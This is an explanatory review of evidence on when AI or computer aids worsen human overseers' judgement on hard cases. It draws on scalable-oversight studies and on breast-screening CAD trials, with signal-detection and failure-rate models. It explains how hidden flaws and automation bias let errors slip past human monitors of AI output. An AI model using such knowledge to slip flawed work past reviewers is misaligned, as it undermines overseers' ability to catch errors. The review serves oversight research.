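# When AI assistance makes human overseers worse on the hardest cases

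## What it means for an aid to make hard cases worse

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a prompt, a suggestion, a critique or some evidence before the person decides. Radiologists have read X-rays with computer aids for decades, and people who check the output of AI models now use aids that are usually AI models themselves. In that setting, the overseer is the person who accepts, corrects or rewards an output, the overseen model is the model that produced it, and the assistant is the model that helps the overseer check it. Aids often raise the overall share of correct decisions, but they can lower it on some kinds of case at the same time. When people already struggle with those cases, the aid makes them worse where their accuracy was already low, and the overall average doesn't show it.

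AI safety researchers care whether aid makes hard cases worse because most proposed solutions to scalable oversight give the overseer AI help. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills needed for a task. An older definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces to 2016, was about training AI effectively with only a small amount of human supervision. "Scalable" can also suggest just covering many outputs, so *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses "amplified oversight" instead. Bodkin and colleagues find no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The same labs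 report that AI writes three quarters or more of their new code, so people already have a large amount of AI work to review.

Suppose an overseer has to approve a ten-page AI answer about a child's medication that contains five false statements. Reading alone for an hour, the overseer would find three of them, including an adult dose that the answer applies to the child. With an assistant, the overseer gets a list of four suspect statements, confirms in ten minutes that all four are false, and approves the rest. The overseer catches one more error this way but misses the dose, because the assistant didn't list it and the overseer, with a list that looked complete, never read that page closely. The aid did damage here because the overseer would have caught the dose alone. If no unaided reader would have caught it, the aid would only have failed to help, though the finished review would look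 the same.

### Hard for whom

A case can be hard for unaided people, meaning that many of them get it wrong, or hard for the aid. It can also be hard because the flaw is hidden or persuasive. The output then looks finished and passes the obvious checks, even if anyone would understand the flaw once it was pointed out.

Cases that are hard for people are often hard for the model too. A blurred X-ray, for example, is difficult for both the radiologist and the software to read. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared lay raters with GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, and found that many of the items the model got wrong were also hard for people. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the raters' majority vote was right 12.5% of the time and the model 19.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%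 of all test items.

But the overlap is far from complete. On BIG-Bench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, people scored 29.7% and the model 61.6%, so the model could handle many items that were hard for people. On a deception task called Hidden Agenda, the two scored about the same (83.3% and 81.7%) but erred on different items. People detected social manipulation, while the model detected technical threats. Testing experts or a stronger model would change these figures.

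People can miss hidden flaws even when they have the skill to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent that delivered correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the checks, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Similarly, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people reading an agent's long step-by-step log overlooked small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display let them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

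### Dependence, harm, and harm on hard cases

Studies of aids support three different claims, which discussions often conflate. Here $A$ is aided accuracy and $U$ is unaided accuracy, each measured on a stated set of cases.

- **Dependence:** $A_{\text{aid wrong}} < A_{\text{aid right}}$. People do worse where the aid is wrong than where it is right. Measuring this takes only aided people and a record of when the aid failed.
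- **Harm:** $A < U$ on the same cases. This needs unaided people, or the same people before they see the aid, answering those very cases.
- **Harm concentrated on hard cases:** $A - U$ is negative on hard cases, and lower there than on easy ones. This needs unaided answers on both, plus a separate measure of which cases are hard.

Dependence on an aid is easy to find but is weak evidence of harm, because the cases an aid gets wrong tend to be hard anyway. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, asked 69 physicians to diagnose chest X-rays. With an AI diagnosis on screen, physicians were right on 64% of the images where the AI was right and 27% of those where it was wrong. Solomon and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of excessive trust, though they add that the images the AI got wrong may simply have been harder.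 Their results without an AI diagnosis support the second explanation. Physicians then scored 45% and 24% on the same two groups, so more than half of the 37-point gap was there without any advice. On the images the AI got wrong, aided physicians did three points better than unaided ones, so there was dependence but no detectable harm. The study could have missed a harm, however, because each physician saw only about one such image per condition and the confidence intervals are nearly 30 points wide.

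The same baseline gap appears in fact-checking. Jain and colleagues examined sentences on which an AI checker had low confidence. Unaided raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences the checker judged correctly and 61.5% of those it misjudged. Jain and colleagues therefore count over-reliance, which is following an aid where one's own judgement would have been better, only where aided raters are less accurate than unaided raters.

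Some studies with a proper baseline do find harm. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed public data from experiments in which people answered, saw AI advice and answered again. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 34.0% on art judgements, and from 51.0% to 43.9% among dermatology practitioners with an average of 15 years' experience. This before-and-after design may well understate the harm an aid does in ordinary use, because people who have already committed to an answer have a reason to stick with it. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which human-AI teams did worse when people saw the AI's answer before trying the problem themselves.

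A separate unaided group avoids that difficulty. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, wrote questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, then compared people with and without access to it. Those with access almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. The experiment shows clear harm, but because the questions were chosen so that the AI would get them wrong, it cannot show whether the harm is greater on harder questions than on easier ones.

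A missing baseline misleads most in that last comparison. In a trip-planning experiment that Liu also reanalysed, accuracy under wrong advice varied from 21% to 72% across conditions and was strongly associated with the complexity of the trip (p < 0.001). This association doesn't show that wrong advice does the most damage on complex problems, because people had done badly on those problems before seeing any advice. Once Liu adjusted for the first answers, the association was no longer significant (p = 0.119), and the average drop after advice was under two percentage points.

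If researchers label cases hard because ten unaided people did badly on them, some cases will get the label through bad luck, and a new group would do better on them even without the aid. Comparing aided people with the original ten then makes an aid that did nothing look helpful on hard cases. Researchers can avoid this by using one unaided group to sort the cases by difficulty and another as the baseline.

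### Which way the overseer errs

Accuracy also doesn't show whether an overseer's mistakes are misses or false alarms. A miss is a real flaw the overseer fails to catch, and a false alarm is an objection to a sound output. Sensitivity is the share of real flaws the overseer catches (hits), and specificity is the share of sound outputs the overseer passes.

Both depend on two further things, which signal detection theory separates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the theory as a framework for human oversight of AI. In its simplest version every output arouses some degree of suspicion, flawed outputs arouse more on average, and the overseer objects whenever suspicion passes a certain line. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that flawed and sound outputs arouse, in standard deviations. The decision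 threshold, written c, is where the overseer draws the line. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the usual formulas to the checking of AI-assisted work:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, $FA$ the false-alarm rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A positive c means reluctance to object. (Much of the literature calls d′ "sensitivity", which invites confusion with the hit rate.)

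In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The table uses these experts as a realistic starting point and compares them with two invented overseers, each judging 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs.

| Overseer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | d′ | c | Accuracy |
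|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EduPanel* experts | 44 | 56 | 10 | 90 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 67% |
| Suspicious overseer | 90 | 10 | 56 | 44 | 1.13 | −0.72 | 67% |
| More discerning overseer | 61 | 39 | 5 | 95 | 1.92 | 0.68 | 78% |

The experts and the suspicious overseer have the same accuracy and the same ability to tell flawed from sound, but one lets through more than five times as many flaws as the other. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations of AI decision support miss such shifts when they report only accuracy and agreement with the AI.

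In an extreme example, *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five AI models audit recommendations that came with more or less detailed accounts of how they had supposedly been checked. The models caught nearly every planted error however detailed the accounts were, since the evidence against it was always visible. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model's rate of wrongly rejecting correct work rose from 58% to 96%.

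An aid can do harm in either way. An overseer may take the lack of a flag from the assistant as reassurance and demand stronger evidence before objecting, which raises the threshold. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports, or fails to report, without enough checking. The overseer may also stop looking at whatever the assistant did not flag, which lowers discrimination. Stricter instructions might fix the first problem, but they do much less for the second because the overseer hasn't read the unflagged passages.

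A high threshold can also be perfectly sensible. Objecting pays, according to the same theory, only when the evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times likelier for a flawed output than for a sound one:

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})} \cdot \frac{V_{\text{pass}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{hit}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Here $V$ is the value of a correct decision and $C$ is the cost of an error. If one output in twenty is flawed and the stakes are equal for flawed and sound outputs, the threshold $\beta^*$ is 19. If catching a flaw matters 19 times as much as passing a sound output, $\beta^*$ drops to 1. So a threshold that suits routine work can be badly wrong for rare, costly errors.

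A study needs sound cases as well as flawed ones, because on flawed cases alone, accuracy is the same as the hit rate, and someone who suspects every case looks skilled. In the art data, Liu found that the people who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42).

### Testing oversight when the overseer cannot check

All of these measurements require someone who knows the right answers, but scalable oversight concerns tasks where the overseer does not know them. Sandwiching is the standard workaround. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less reliable than experts. The non-experts then use the oversight method being tested to get reliable work out of the model, without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end. The non-experts stand in for humanity facing a model it cannot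 check. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a variant in which the non-experts are users who cannot fully specify what they want or verify what they get, and an expert who took no part in the work scores how well the final document matches the users' intent.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of sandwiching, with existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants who could chat with a model averaged 75% on difficult exam questions, against 57% unaided. On questions about a long story under a five-minute limit, they averaged 77%, against 49%. These gains are large, but the design could not show whether the help did harm on particular cases, because the aided and unaided conditions in both tasks used separate samples of 100 questions. The researchers also dropped two participants who did very well alone, because sandwiching presupposes people who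 lack the model's skills. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where assistance fails to help. It also removes people whose accuracy a bad aid could reduce the most.

The worry about assisted oversight has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, the aid does not help on the cases where overseers need it. Xu and colleagues found something like this when they showed raters the model's two likeliest answers on items where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's preferred answer was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. If that is the only problem, overseers do no worse than they would alone, and the danger is that an organisation will see their better average and trust them with more.

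In the strong form, help worsens overseers' judgement on hard cases, so they would catch more of the hard flaws without the assistant. The possible harm is limited by how often people catch a flaw unaided. If 5% of them do, an aid can lower that rate by at most five percentage points. Among hard cases, the effect can therefore be largest on those that many people miss but the best overseers catch. The best-known support for the strong form comes from breast screening, where computer prompts appeared to make the most skilled readers miss some of the cancers that were hardest to see.

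## Computer prompts in breast screening

In breast screening, a reader, usually a radiologist, examines X-rays of a woman's breasts (mammograms) and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Even experts overlook some tumours that a later panel can find on the same films, and since 1998 readers have been able to use software meant to reduce such misses. The early market leader was the R2 ImageChecker M1000, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in June of that year to mark regions of interest on routine mammograms. The reader looks at the films as usual, then at a copy on which the software has marked suspicious areas, and then decides. These marks, or prompts, are meant only to draw attention to an area, and the reader still judges whether it looks malignant.

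The software marked up to 90% of cancers in one early evaluation, but it also marked many harmless features. One study found about two prompts per case. Since few women in a screening programme have cancer, readers have to dismiss nearly all the prompts.

### The UK trial

Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening*, tested the ImageChecker for the UK's national screening programme. Fifty readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians) from five screening centres read 180 cases with known outcomes, including 60 cancers. Screening had caught 40 of these cancers and missed the other 20, although an expert panel later judged that signs of them were present on the films. Every reader read every case twice, with and without prompts, in random order and at least a week apart.

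On average, the prompts made no significant difference. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 76% to 80% both with and without prompts, and specificity was almost the same. Taylor and colleagues then tried a second set of films, chosen to favour the software. Readers had previously missed all 44 cancers in this set, and the researchers preferentially included cancers that the software had marked. With prompts, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81%, just short of statistical significance.

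Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, examined the individual decisions from the first set and rejected one obvious explanation, that readers ignored the prompts. Without prompts, the readers had failed to recall a cancer 741 times, and in 314 of those instances the software had marked the right spot. If readers had acted on every correct prompt and otherwise read as before, sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points. With prompts, they still missed those correctly marked cancers 279 times, so the prompts prevented only about a ninth of the misses they could have.

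Alberdi and colleagues next counted the cases on which the same reader decided differently in the two conditions.

| Case | Right only with prompts | Right only without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 147 | 113 |
| Cancer, not correctly marked | 73 | 89 |
| Healthy, no marks | 103 | 42 |
| Healthy, with marks | 443 | 495 |

Experts often change their minds on a second reading, so the numbers in both columns are large. But the changes favour the prompted readings where the software was right and the unprompted readings where it was wrong, and for cancers this contrast is statistically significant (p = 0.027). This is evidence that the prompts influenced readers, but much weaker evidence that they did harm. Of the cancers that the software had not marked correctly, readers missed 57.1% without prompts and 59.4% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

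The software was designed to point out cancers, but the error rate changed significantly only for healthy cases with no marks. The share of these women whom readers wrongly recalled fell from 15.5% to 9.7%.

### Twenty readers and a less reliable aid

If a blank printout reassures readers about healthy women, it might also reassure them about women with cancer. The trial included too few unmarked cancers to test this. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, put together a new set of 60 cases, half of them cancers. The software had correctly marked 10 of the 30 cancers, marked only the wrong places on 11, and marked nothing on 9. The researchers made the set resemble the trial's in other respects and did not tell readers that the prompts would be much less reliable.

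Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial read the new set with prompts. They caught 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% when they and their colleagues had used prompts in the trial. The team wanted to estimate how often people fail when the software fails, and had not planned a comparison with unaided readers. But a figure this low could mean that the prompts had misled the readers or that the cancers were very hard to see. So the team recruited 19 other readers to read the same films without prompts, and they caught 68%.

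| Case | Correct with prompts | Correct without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The gap is widest on the nine unmarked cancers. At least 18 of the 20 readers with prompts passed each of seven of these cancers as healthy. Two of the nine were not recalled by anyone in that group, whereas six unaided readers recalled one of the two and four recalled the other.

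The main weakness of the comparison is that the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they thought of the unaided group only after seeing the first results. The groups had similar experience, but 12 of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without. The group with prompts was therefore better qualified on paper, which makes it harder to attribute its poor results to weaker readers.

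Readers with prompts also did nine points worse on the cancers the software had marked correctly, where the marks should hardly have misled anyone. That difference was not statistically significant. If it nevertheless reflects a real difference between the groups, unrelated to software errors, subtracting it leaves a gap of about 16 points on the unmarked cancers and 4 on those marked in the wrong place. By this rough estimate, most of the damage came from the unmarked cancers.

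Alberdi and colleagues also worried that some of the cancers were invisible. They showed six senior readers where each tumour was and asked how hard it would be to detect. From the answers, they concluded that six of the 30 cancers probably could not be seen on a mammogram. Without those six, readers with prompts caught 61% of the cancers and readers without prompts caught 73%, which is still a significant difference (p < 0.01). On unmarked cancers, the figures became 33% and 54%. However, four of the six excluded cancers had been unmarked, so the comparison on unmarked cancers now covers only five tumours. The tests show that the two groups of readers differed on these films, but they are much weaker evidence that another small set of unmarked cancers would produce a gap of the same size.

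Other researchers have found similar effects by having the same radiologists read with and without prompts. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Zheng and colleagues had seven radiologists read mammograms in five conditions, one without prompts and four with prompts whose error rates the researchers manipulated. When the prompts were less accurate, the radiologists missed more cancers in the areas without prompts. Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, once with detection software and once without. With the software, they were better at detecting the visible cancers it marked and worse at detecting those it left unmarked.

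### Did readers see less, or demand more evidence?

Readers with prompts caught fewer cancers in the 2004 study, but they also passed more healthy cases, 90% against 86%. Part of the drop in sensitivity could therefore come from a greater reluctance to recall anyone (a higher c), and only part from poorer discrimination (a lower d′). Putting the averages into the signal detection formulas gives

$$\text{without prompts:}\quad d' = 0.47 - (-1.08) = 1.55, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.47 - 1.08) = 0.31$$

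$$\text{with prompts:}\quad d' = 0.05 - (-1.28) = 1.33, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.05 - 1.28) = 0.62$$

The changes in threshold and discrimination both reduced the share of cancers that readers caught. If the threshold alone had changed and d′ had stayed at 1.55, readers with a false-alarm rate of 10% would have caught about 60% of the cancers. The change in threshold therefore accounts for roughly half the fall from 68% to 52%, and poorer discrimination accounts for the rest.

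These figures are approximate because the formulas describe one person judging similar cases, whereas the data are averages over readers with different thresholds and tumours of very different visibility. The difference in specificity also narrowly missed statistical significance. Without the six cancers that were probably invisible, and with the same specificities, d′ falls only from 1.69 to 1.56, while c still rises from 0.23 to 0.50. The evidence for a stricter threshold is therefore somewhat better than the evidence for poorer discrimination.

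Prompts can also lower radiologists' threshold for recall. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that had been missed at screening and found later. Prompts raised the share of cancers they caught from 32.2% to 42.1%, but also raised recalls of healthy cases from 16.9% to 23.9%. Under the same formulas, d′ is about 0.5 with or without prompts, while c falls from 0.71 to 0.45 with them. These averages suggest that prompts made the radiologists more willing to recall people but no better at telling cancers from healthy cases. The software marked 82% of the healthy cases in this test and only 40% of those in the 2004 study, which may be why its prompts encouraged recalls here but discouraged them in the earlier study.

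### A missing prompt as reassurance

Readers have some reason to treat a printout with no marks as a good sign. In the trial, each set of 60 cases contained one or two unmarked cancers and at least six unmarked healthy cases, so an unmarked case was a cancer at most one time in four. In real screening, cancer is rare, so an unmarked case is far less likely to be one. The software also marked most mammograms, so the absence of marks was unusual enough to be informative.

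In the 2004 study, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Readers who had learned from the trial how far to trust a blank printout now trusted it too much, and some didn't realize that anything had changed. Of the 20 readers, 10 returned a questionnaire afterwards, and five of those thought the prompts had been more useful than in the trial because there were fewer distracting ones.

Direct observation supports this account. Researchers on the same project watched readers in the trial and in everyday screening, and asked them to think aloud. Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2005 that some readers used the absence of a prompt as evidence against recalling a woman. The device's label warned users not to drop a suspicious finding just because the software had not marked it.

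It is less certain how a missing prompt leads to a missed cancer. Readers may search an unmarked film less carefully, or notice something ambiguous and dismiss it because the software has not marked it. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues also suggest that readers who know prompts are coming may set a stricter threshold at the first look, expecting the software to pick up anything they let go. In that case, no reader would change a decision because of a missing prompt, and hiding the prompts until after a first reading would not solve the problem.

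*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) re-examined the paper forms on which the trial's readers had marked each suspicious spot, to get closer to what they had noticed. It focused on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. These contained 82 separate cancerous features, of which the software had correctly marked 48. When readers could see the prompts, they marked the other 34 features 4.7 percentage points less often than when reading alone, and rated them as suspicious 3.7 points less often. For the 48 correctly prompted features, seeing the prompts raised those rates by only 1.6 and 2.0 points.

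The forms also showed that about 13.5% of recalls of women with cancer were for a spot that wasn't the cancer. Studies that count such recalls as successes overstate how well readers find tumours, with or without an aid.

When a reader doesn't report a tumour, the form may not show whether they never saw it or saw it and dismissed it. Eye tracking can help distinguish the two. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists using AI looked less closely at cases where the AI had missed the cancer.

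### The best readers and the hardest cancers

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, asked who had gained and who had lost in the UK trial. They began by giving every cancer a difficulty score and every reader a skill score, both taken from the readings without prompts:

$$D_i = \text{share of unaided readers who missed cancer } i$$

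$$S_j = \text{sensitivity}_j + \text{specificity}_j - 1$$

A cancer that 20 of the 50 readers missed has a difficulty of 0.4. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero because every unaided reader caught them. A reader who catches 80% of cancers and correctly clears 85% of healthy cases has a skill of 0.65, and one who recalls women at random has a skill of zero, however many they recall. The readers' skill ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

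Each reader saw each cancer once with prompts and once without, which gave only two yes-or-no results for each pairing of reader and cancer, too few to estimate a probability. Povyakalo and colleagues therefore pooled results across similar readers and similar cancers. They fitted one logistic regression to the readings without prompts and another to the readings with them, each predicting the chance that a reader of skill S recalls a cancer of difficulty D. They started each model from a constant and added powers and products of S and D, keeping a term only if it improved the fit by more than a penalty for complexity. Both final models contained products of skill and difficulty, so the effect of a cancer's difficulty depended on the reader's skill.

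The estimated impact of the prompts is the difference between the two fitted probabilities:

$$\text{impact}(D, S) = p_{\text{prompts}}(D, S) - p_{\text{no prompts}}(D, S)$$

With computer prompts, the estimated chance that a reader of skill 0.51 would recall a patient with a cancer of difficulty 0.28 rose from 66% to 75%. For a reader at the top of the skill range (0.758) and a cancer that half the readers missed, the chance fell from 74% to 51%.

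Povyakalo and colleagues then plotted the impact of prompts for all combinations of reader skill and cancer difficulty. They used the plot to split the readers at a skill of 0.65, with 6 above and 44 below, and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, with 45 easier and 15 difficult. In the raw decisions, they found that prompts raised the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled readers on the easier cancers by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028). For the six most skilled readers on the difficult cancers, sensitivity fell by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257).

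| Sensitivity without prompts | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 most skilled readers | 92.2% | 40.4% |
| 44 other readers | 89.8% | 29.3% |
| Software alone | 82.2% | 26.7% |

The software had correctly marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, so it gave the least help on the cases where readers needed it most. The six best readers had the most to lose on these cancers because they caught about 40% of them unaided. A fall of 14.5 points brings their rate to about 26%, slightly below the other 44 readers' unaided rate.

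The effects involve few decisions. Without prompts, the six readers caught difficult cancers in 36 of 89 attempts, and the loss with prompts amounts to about 13 of those catches. The other readers' gain of 0.016 amounts to about 32 extra catches over nearly 2,000 decisions. Averaging over the whole trial combines these changes into a slight improvement that is indistinguishable from chance.

### How far to trust the loss among the best readers

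Thirteen catches by six people are weak evidence for a general claim about expertise. The 89 decisions are also not independent, because the same six readers made them about the same 15 tumours. Povyakalo and colleagues also chose the group boundaries after seeing where the losses were. A confidence interval assumes that researchers fixed the groups in advance, and researchers who can move the boundaries will find a group with a large loss more often than the interval implies. Povyakalo and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, which seems right.

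Regression to the mean is a more specific objection. If 50 people take a test, the top six are usually good but also somewhat lucky, so they tend to score lower on a second test even if nothing has changed. The researchers picked the six best readers by their results without prompts and used those same results as the baseline. Any luck in those results would make the readers seem to do worse with prompts.

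Povyakalo and colleagues reply that readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity (p = 0.08). The argument has some force, because if high scores came mostly from passing healthy cases correctly, choosing readers by skill would not select those who had been lucky with cancers. But a p-value of 0.08 from 50 readers does not prove that the two are unrelated, and on the difficult cancers the six started 11 points ahead of the other readers. If that whole lead was luck and their true unaided rate was the same 29.3% as the others', regression to the mean would explain 11 of the 14.5 points. This is an extreme assumption, since skilled readers presumably have some real advantage, but luck could still account for a good part of the lead.

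Sorting the cancers by those same unaided readings creates a bias in the opposite direction, because some cancers will have counted as difficult by chance. With 50 readers per tumour, this bias should be small.

The earlier analysis, from 2008, provides a better answer to the objection. Alberdi and colleagues measured skill and difficulty over both conditions together, so a lucky reading without prompts counted no more than a lucky reading with them. They still estimated a significant loss for the most skilled 10–20% of readers, on features missed in about half of all readings. This makes it less likely that regression to the mean produced the whole effect. However, the analysis used the same readers and films, so it isn't an independent replication.

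The 2008 estimate also complicates the explanation. It concerned cancerous features that the software had marked correctly, so reassurance from a missing prompt can't account for it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts may distract the best readers. They also suggest that, after so many false prompts, skilled readers may come to treat a prompt on a doubtful feature as a reason to be less suspicious of it.

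Several experiments with different readers and films support the claim that readers miss more cancers when a familiar aid fails to mark them. The claim that the best readers' performance drops most on the hardest cases comes from one trial, and is better treated as a hypothesis to test elsewhere.

### Prompts in everyday screening

Test sets contain far more cancers than ordinary clinics see, and readers may behave differently when a mistake affects a real patient. Early results from practice were modest. Ridley (2005), in *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection*, reported that, in a UK study of 6,111 women, prompts raised the sensitivity of a single reader by 1.3%, while a second human reader raised it by 8.2%. A larger UK trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), compared one reader using prompts with two readers in 31,057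 randomly assigned women. This comparison mattered to a programme short of radiologists, but the trial had no group of single unaided readers, so it could not show whether prompts made anyone worse.

In the United States, use of the software spread quickly after the public insurer Medicare raised its payments for it in 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screenings either way. The results were no better after the researchers excluded each radiologist's first year with the software, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit.

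Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it, a statistically significant difference. Lehman and colleagues found this concerning but advised caution because the result came from a subgroup. These radiologists also read different women's mammograms with and without the software, often at different sites, and half of them used it for at least 93% of their readings. Lehman and colleagues didn't sort cancers by how hard they were to see, so the study cannot show whether the extra misses were the subtle ones.

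These results concern older software, and current AI marks mammograms far more accurately, but accuracy alone does not determine whether an aid helps. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that the same software could help in one clinic and do harm in another, depending on the readers and the mix of cases. Members of the same group had already built a mathematical model of how human and machine failures combine, which can be used to work out when the harm outweighs the benefit.

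## How to calculate where an aid starts to do harm

Before the main analyses of the UK screening trial appeared, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi proposed a model for predicting how often a reader using computer prompts would miss a cancer (*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, 2003). They wanted to apply trial results to the clinic, where the mix of easy and difficult cases may differ.

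Strigini and colleagues first modelled the intended procedure, in which readers complete their own search before seeing the software's prompts, and the prompts only add places to examine. A cancer goes unexamined only if both the reader and the software overlook it. If the reader overlooks 20% of cancers and the software 10%, and the two fail independently, only 2% go unexamined. On these assumptions, prompts can never make a reader overlook more cancers. Strigini and colleagues dropped this model because they couldn't be sure that readers followed the procedure, or that they judged a prompted spot as they would judge one they had found themselves.

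Their second model makes no assumption about how the aid influences the reader. It divides cases into classes of similar difficulty. For each class $x$, $p(x)$ is its share of all cases and $m(x)$ is the aid's error rate. The reader's failure rate is $s(x)$ when the aid succeeds and $f(x)$ when it fails, and $t(x) = f(x) - s(x)$ is the difference that the aid's failure makes. The joint failure rate, meaning how often the reader with the aid gets a case wrong, is then

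$$F = \sum_x p(x)\,\big[(1-m(x))\,s(x) + m(x)\,f(x)\big] = \sum_x p(x)\,\big[s(x) + m(x)\,t(x)\big]$$

Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with made-up but realistic numbers for missed cancers. (The same equations work for false alarms, with separate rates.)

| | Share of cases | Aid's error rate | Reader fails when aid succeeds | Reader fails when aid fails | t | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
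| Easy | 80% | 7% | 14% | 18% | 0.04 | 0.143 |
| Difficult | 20% | 41% | 40% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.605 |

Weighting the last column by the shares gives a joint failure rate of 0.235. If engineers can cut the aid's error rate tenfold on only one class, improving it on difficult cases lowers the joint rate to 0.198, while improving it on easy cases lowers the rate only to 0.233. Easy cases are four times as common, but readers do almost as well on them when the aid is wrong as when it is right. Improving the aid on difficult cases still helps more if they make up only 10% of the total. The joint rate then starts at 0.189 and falls to 0.171 with the improvement on difficult cases, or to 0.187 with the improvement on easy ones.

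With the 80/20 mix, the joint failure rate would still be 0.192 if the aid never failed, because readers get some cases wrong even with correct prompts. Reducing it further would require a change in the readers.

### Why average error rates mislead

A buyer might know only the aid's average error rate and the average difference its failures make. Those two numbers aren't enough. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Applied to $m(x)\,t(x)$, this gives

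$$F = E[s] + E[m]\,E[t] + \mathrm{cov}(m, t)$$

where $E$ is the average over classes, weighted by how common they are. In the example, the averages are 0.192 for $s$, 0.138 for $m$ and 0.132 for $t$. Without the covariance term they predict a joint failure rate of 0.210. The true rate is 0.235, and the covariance supplies the missing 0.025. It is positive because the aid fails most often on the difficult cases, which are also the cases where its failure makes the most difference to the reader.

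So people can fail at quite different rates with two aids that have the same average accuracy. Strigini and colleagues advise designers to improve the aid on cases where $t$ is high, provided those cases are reasonably common, even if its average accuracy barely improves.

### Why t is not a measure of harm

$t$ measures dependence, in the sense used earlier. Strigini and colleagues warn against interpreting it as the damage a wrong aid does or the benefit of a perfect one, because the model contains no unaided readers. On the difficult cases above, readers fail 90% of the time when the aid fails and 40% when it succeeds, so $t$ is 0.5 however often they would fail alone. If they would fail 90% of the time alone, the aid's failures do no harm, and its successes lower their failure rate by 50 percentage points. If they would fail only 40% of the time alone, the aid raises their failure rate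 by 50 points when it fails and doesn't help when it succeeds.

An aid may also do harm when $t$ is low. Readers who have learned to ignore it completely have a $t$ of zero, but it may still distract them and make them perform worse than they would alone.

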